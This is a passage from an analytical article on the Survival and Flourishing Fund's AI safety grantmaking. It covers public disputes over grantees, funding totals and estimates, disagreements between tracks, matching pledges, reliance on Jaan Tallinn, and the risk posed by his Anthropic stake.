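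ALLFED's Dave Denkenberger then contacted Mowshowitz, and they talked by phone for several hours. ALLFED revised its model to include the years since the study's data ended and to lower the annual risk in future years. ALLFED still considered its work highly competitive with AI safety as a use of money. Mowshowitz was satisfied and added a postscript saying he had no worries about ALLFED's good faith. He now thought it had left the error in place because the point was hard to understand without the right background.

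The private process had identified the problem but not resolved it. Publication gave ALLFED a chance to answer, brought in a reader who could explain the disagreement, and led to a better estimate. It also took hours of two people's time, which would be hard to repeat for every applicant in a round with 88 recommendations.

The other dispute was about the AI Objectives Institute, which had applied through the Foresight Institute. Mowshowitz called it the only funded organization he considered actively harmful. He believed the AI Objectives Institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda.

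A co-founder of the institute replied that it was trying hard not to have an agenda, but conceded that its first public statements had probably emphasized market failures too much and the harm regulation can do too little. The co-founder said the institute wanted to reduce both. Mowshowitz agreed to a call but did not withdraw his criticism. He thought they disagreed about more than politics, and that if the institute really had no agenda, its statements were highly misleading. Another commenter questioned the idea behind the project, arguing that a market has no built-in goal to correct.

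The two sides did not reach agreement in the thread, but readers could compare the accusation with the institute's account, and the institute learned why a recommender had opposed it.

This exchange happened only because the recommenders had given up their power to keep a grant off the public list. Mowshowitz said he would otherwise have felt obliged to use that power against the institute, and that if a veto had hidden the institute's name, he would have left it out of his post.

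## Changing amounts, one donor, and how other funders compare

Before each round, SFF estimates how much it will recommend, which gives applicants a rough idea of what is available. Adding up the rounds announced by the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives these yearly totals:

| Year | Total | SFF's estimates beforehand | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | $1–2 million | |
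| 2020 | $5.4 million | $3.3–4.5 million | +171% |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | $17–22 million | +256% |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | $13–18 million | −7% |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $19–31 million | +134% |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $6–19 million | −43% |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $10–20 million | +46% |

In six years the total more than doubled three times and fell twice. The fall in 2024 would be 27% if the 2023 figure excluded the Lightspeed Grants money.

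SFF now regularly gives more than it estimates. This is better than giving less, which could leave organizations with staff they hired in expectation of money that never arrived. But an organization that believed the 2025 estimate might have asked for too little or not applied at all. SFF's range for 2026 is $20 million to $40 million, which is anywhere from 43% less to 15% more than in 2025.

An applicant's chances also depend on how much other applicants need. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, there were even more high-quality applications in 2025 than in 2024, and many of the organizations were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. Although SFF distributed 80% more in 2025 than in 2021, good applicants faced much stiffer competition.

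Individual grants can change by a larger percentage than the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated adding $15 million to its 2025 round, which would have increased the total by 43% but more than tripled the recommended grant to METR, from $548,000 to about $1.76 million.

### What a returning grantee can expect

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells past grantees that they must apply again, that earlier funding does not guarantee more, and that the rules often change from round to round. It ran two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has run one a year since, so a rejected organization now waits longer to reapply.

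A round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 Main Round were due on April 22, and SFF planned to pay successful applicants between September and the end of the year. An organization that needs money sooner would have to apply for a Speculation Grant and might not get one.

How much this matters depends on the grantee's other income. In late 2025 Mowshowitz described the AI Futures Project as comfortably funded for the medium term, thanks to private donations and its SFF grant. Lightcone was more exposed, with costs he put at about $3 million a year, partly offset by income from its event venue. SFF's 2025 recommendation gave Lightcone $811,000 outright, or 27% of those costs, and up to $500,000 more as a Matching Pledge. If the next year's recommenders were less enthusiastic, Lightcone could face a large budget shortfall.

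Mowshowitz thinks that making people justify their work repeatedly does real damage, because those who worry about running out of money choose less ambitious projects and spend time making their work look good to evaluators. He advises donors to give people who have done exceptional work some freedom from having to prove themselves every year. He was addressing donors in general, but the advice fits poorly with SFF's practice of starting afresh each round.

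SFF's practice does have an advantage for newcomers. Money promised to last year's grantees is not available to anyone else, so more continuity would probably make the insider problem worse.

### How much depends on the evaluator

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, different tracks sometimes recommended very different amounts for the same organization. The Main Track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, and the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom Track $77,000. Four of the ten largest recommendations, including those for MIRI and Lightcone, came almost entirely from one track.

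As with MIRI, these gaps exaggerate the disagreement, because one track's money reduces the value of another's. If a charity that could use $1 million is the Freedom Track's first choice and the Main Track's tenth, the published figures may be $1 million from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track, even though the Main Track might have funded all of it if the Freedom Track hadn't existed.

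Something like this may have happened to PIBBSS. SFF did not list it among its further funding opportunities, so even with another $15 million in the round, it would have received less than $100,000 more, and less than 10% of what it had asked for. The recommenders who liked PIBBSS apparently thought it had nearly enough money, so the $12,000 it got from the Main Track is weak evidence that recommenders thought poorly of it.

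Small grants were more likely to rely on a single track. Of the 88 recommendations, 30 came from one track, with nothing from the other two or from the simulated average recommender. These 30 total only $4.5 million, or 13% of the money. They include $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for people new to the field.

Speculation Grants allow another comparison, because Speculators decide before the recommenders do. In seven cases, Speculators had already given an organization more than the recommenders later recommended. The Secure AI Project had received $520,000 and the recommenders suggested $383,000, while the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 and they suggested $85,000. The list omits any applicant that Speculators funded and recommenders then rejected completely, so there may have been more than seven cases.

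### What Matching Pledges do to a budget

SFF hopes Matching Pledges will bring in other donors, who may keep giving after the pledges run out. These pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations.

In the short run, a pledge makes a grantee's income less certain than an outright grant would. An organization with a pledge of up to $200,000, paid at $2 for each outside dollar, ends up with $300,000 if it raises $100,000 from other donors. If it raises only $50,000, it collects half the pledge and ends up with $150,000. An outright grant of $200,000 would have left it with $250,000.

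Until the pledge runs out, outside gifts of *g* matched at a rate of *r* produce a total of

*g* × (1 + *r*).

Any percentage fall in outside gifts therefore cuts the total by the same percentage.

Several large grantees (PIBBSS, MIRI, Palisade, FAR AI and METR) accepted much of this risk by taking everything beyond their Speculation Grants as pledges. PIBBSS could count on only $20,000 of its $1,014,000. The grantees chose these terms, but the algorithm's boost gave them a reason to accept more uncertainty than they might have wanted.

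Whether pledges widen the pool of donors depends on where the matching gifts come from. A donor who moves $10,000 from one AI safety charity to another to trigger a match helps the second charity but adds nothing to the field.

### From several Funders to one

SFF used to have more than one large donor. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb was a Funder alongside Tallinn in the second round of 2021, and the Future of Life Institute was one in late 2023. By 2025 only Tallinn was left. The only sign of a change so far is the small 2026 grant that also lists Moskovitz as a source.

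SFF has no endowment. Longterm Wiki describes it as a "virtual fund" that coordinates other people's giving rather than holding assets as a traditional foundation does. If Tallinn stopped giving, the recommenders would have no money to distribute.

SFF's usual defence is that Tallinn delegates the decisions. That is a good answer to the worry that his personal tastes determine who gets money, but all the money the twelve recommenders allocate still comes from him.

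SFF has also tried to find other donors. It publishes its further funding opportunities and may share applications with other Funders who might be interested. It does not take ordinary donations, but someone with at least $250,000 can join a round as a Funder. According to Mowshowitz, it especially wants Americans who can support political organizations.

One of SFF's grantees has created a more direct alternative, Lightcone Commons, which lets several funders use the same evaluators. It splits the cost of a project among the funders who want to support it, in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. It has completed its first round. Grantees get a wider range of donors but no firmer promise of support, because funders can leave at any time.

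### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Tallinn's wealth now depends heavily on Anthropic, one of the companies whose work SFF's grantees worry about. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026).

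Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The company's value briefly passed $2 trillion and ended the day at $1.27 trillion, more than a third below its peak.

Searches in early December found no published figure for Tallinn's stake. At the first day's closing price, less than 0.1% of Anthropic was worth $1 billion. Ignoring taxes and investment returns, $1 billion could fund a round the size of 2025's every year for more than 28 years. If the shares then lost 80% of their value, the remaining $200 million would last less than six years. SFF could therefore survive even a severe crash for a while, if Tallinn was willing to keep giving as much each year despite his losses.

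Some people who think about AI safety funding worry about a fall that large. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied up in AI, but gives no figures for either.

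The stake also creates a conflict of interest. Tallinn gains when Anthropic does well, while some SFF grantees want to restrict AI companies or expose their failings. Because he influences the rounds, a grantee might hesitate to criticize Anthropic.

Tallinn's public statements suggest otherwise. In December 2026 he told the BBC that the process of using AI to build more AI "needs to stop" (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He also approved of the US government's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which an investor who cared mainly about his shares would be unlikely to welcome. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which profiles donors in the field, lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities.

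A sceptic could reply that a halt would help the companies already in front. Tallinn would let people keep using current models during a moratorium, so Anthropic could go on selling its products while newcomers could not catch up. The BBC noted a similar suspicion about industry calls for regulation. But Anthropic's share price presumably reflects hopes for much better models, which a long halt would disappoint.

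SFF's grants fit better with his stated views than with his financial interest. The 2025 list includes $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers. But SFF does not name rejected applicants, so outsiders can't check whether critics of Anthropic do worse than critics of its competitors.

### Whether other funders spread the risk

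The obvious other funders for an organization that wants to depend less on SFF are Coefficient Giving and the much smaller LTFF. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work.

Coefficient Giving can make far larger commitments than SFF. The research organization Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from it, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That grant is larger than SFF's entire 2025 round and can pay for years of work, whereas SFF grantees usually reapply after one year.

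The LTFF funds smaller projects. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written from inside the fund, argues that the LTFF serves early-stage researchers outside the big AI companies and people trying to move into the field. It estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. The LTFF could replace a small SFF grant to one researcher, but it would struggle to replace SFF's grants to Lightcone or MIRI.

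The fund also says it quickly supports promising work, including unusual projects that other funders might avoid. SFF's Speculation Grants meet some of the same need.

If Tallinn lost interest in AI safety, grantees would have some protection because Coefficient Giving and the LTFF would still have money to give. These funders offer less protection against a fall in AI shares. Coefficient Giving has relied mostly on the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its hopes for growth depend on the AI companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan points out that, as a result, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value.

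New donors may share the same weakness. Nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires when it listed, and about 600 may now hold more than $100 million each, according to estimates Cameron cites. Mowshowitz expects employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to become an important source of donations. They could greatly increase the number of AI safety donors, but many would own shares in the same two companies.

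A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* donors give equal amounts, that each donor's giving varies from year to year by a typical amount *σ*, and that the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The typical variation in the total, as a share of the total, is then

*σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*),

where *σ* is also a share of each donor's giving. With five donors whose fortunes are unrelated, the total varies only 45% as much as one donor's giving would. If the correlation is 0.8 because they all own AI shares, it varies 92% as much. Five donors are then hardly safer than one.

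Donors can escape the problem by moving from Anthropic shares into cash or a broad mix of investments, so that a fall in Anthropic's price does them much less harm. Even that might not be enough, because one of Chen's commenters says some Anthropic employees think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy.

Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be less useful if AI progress had stalled. That argument holds only if the shares fall because AI progress has stalled. Chen gave the counterexample of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's AI. Tallinn's shares could then lose most of their value while the rival kept building more powerful systems, and SFF's grantees would have less money while they still needed it.
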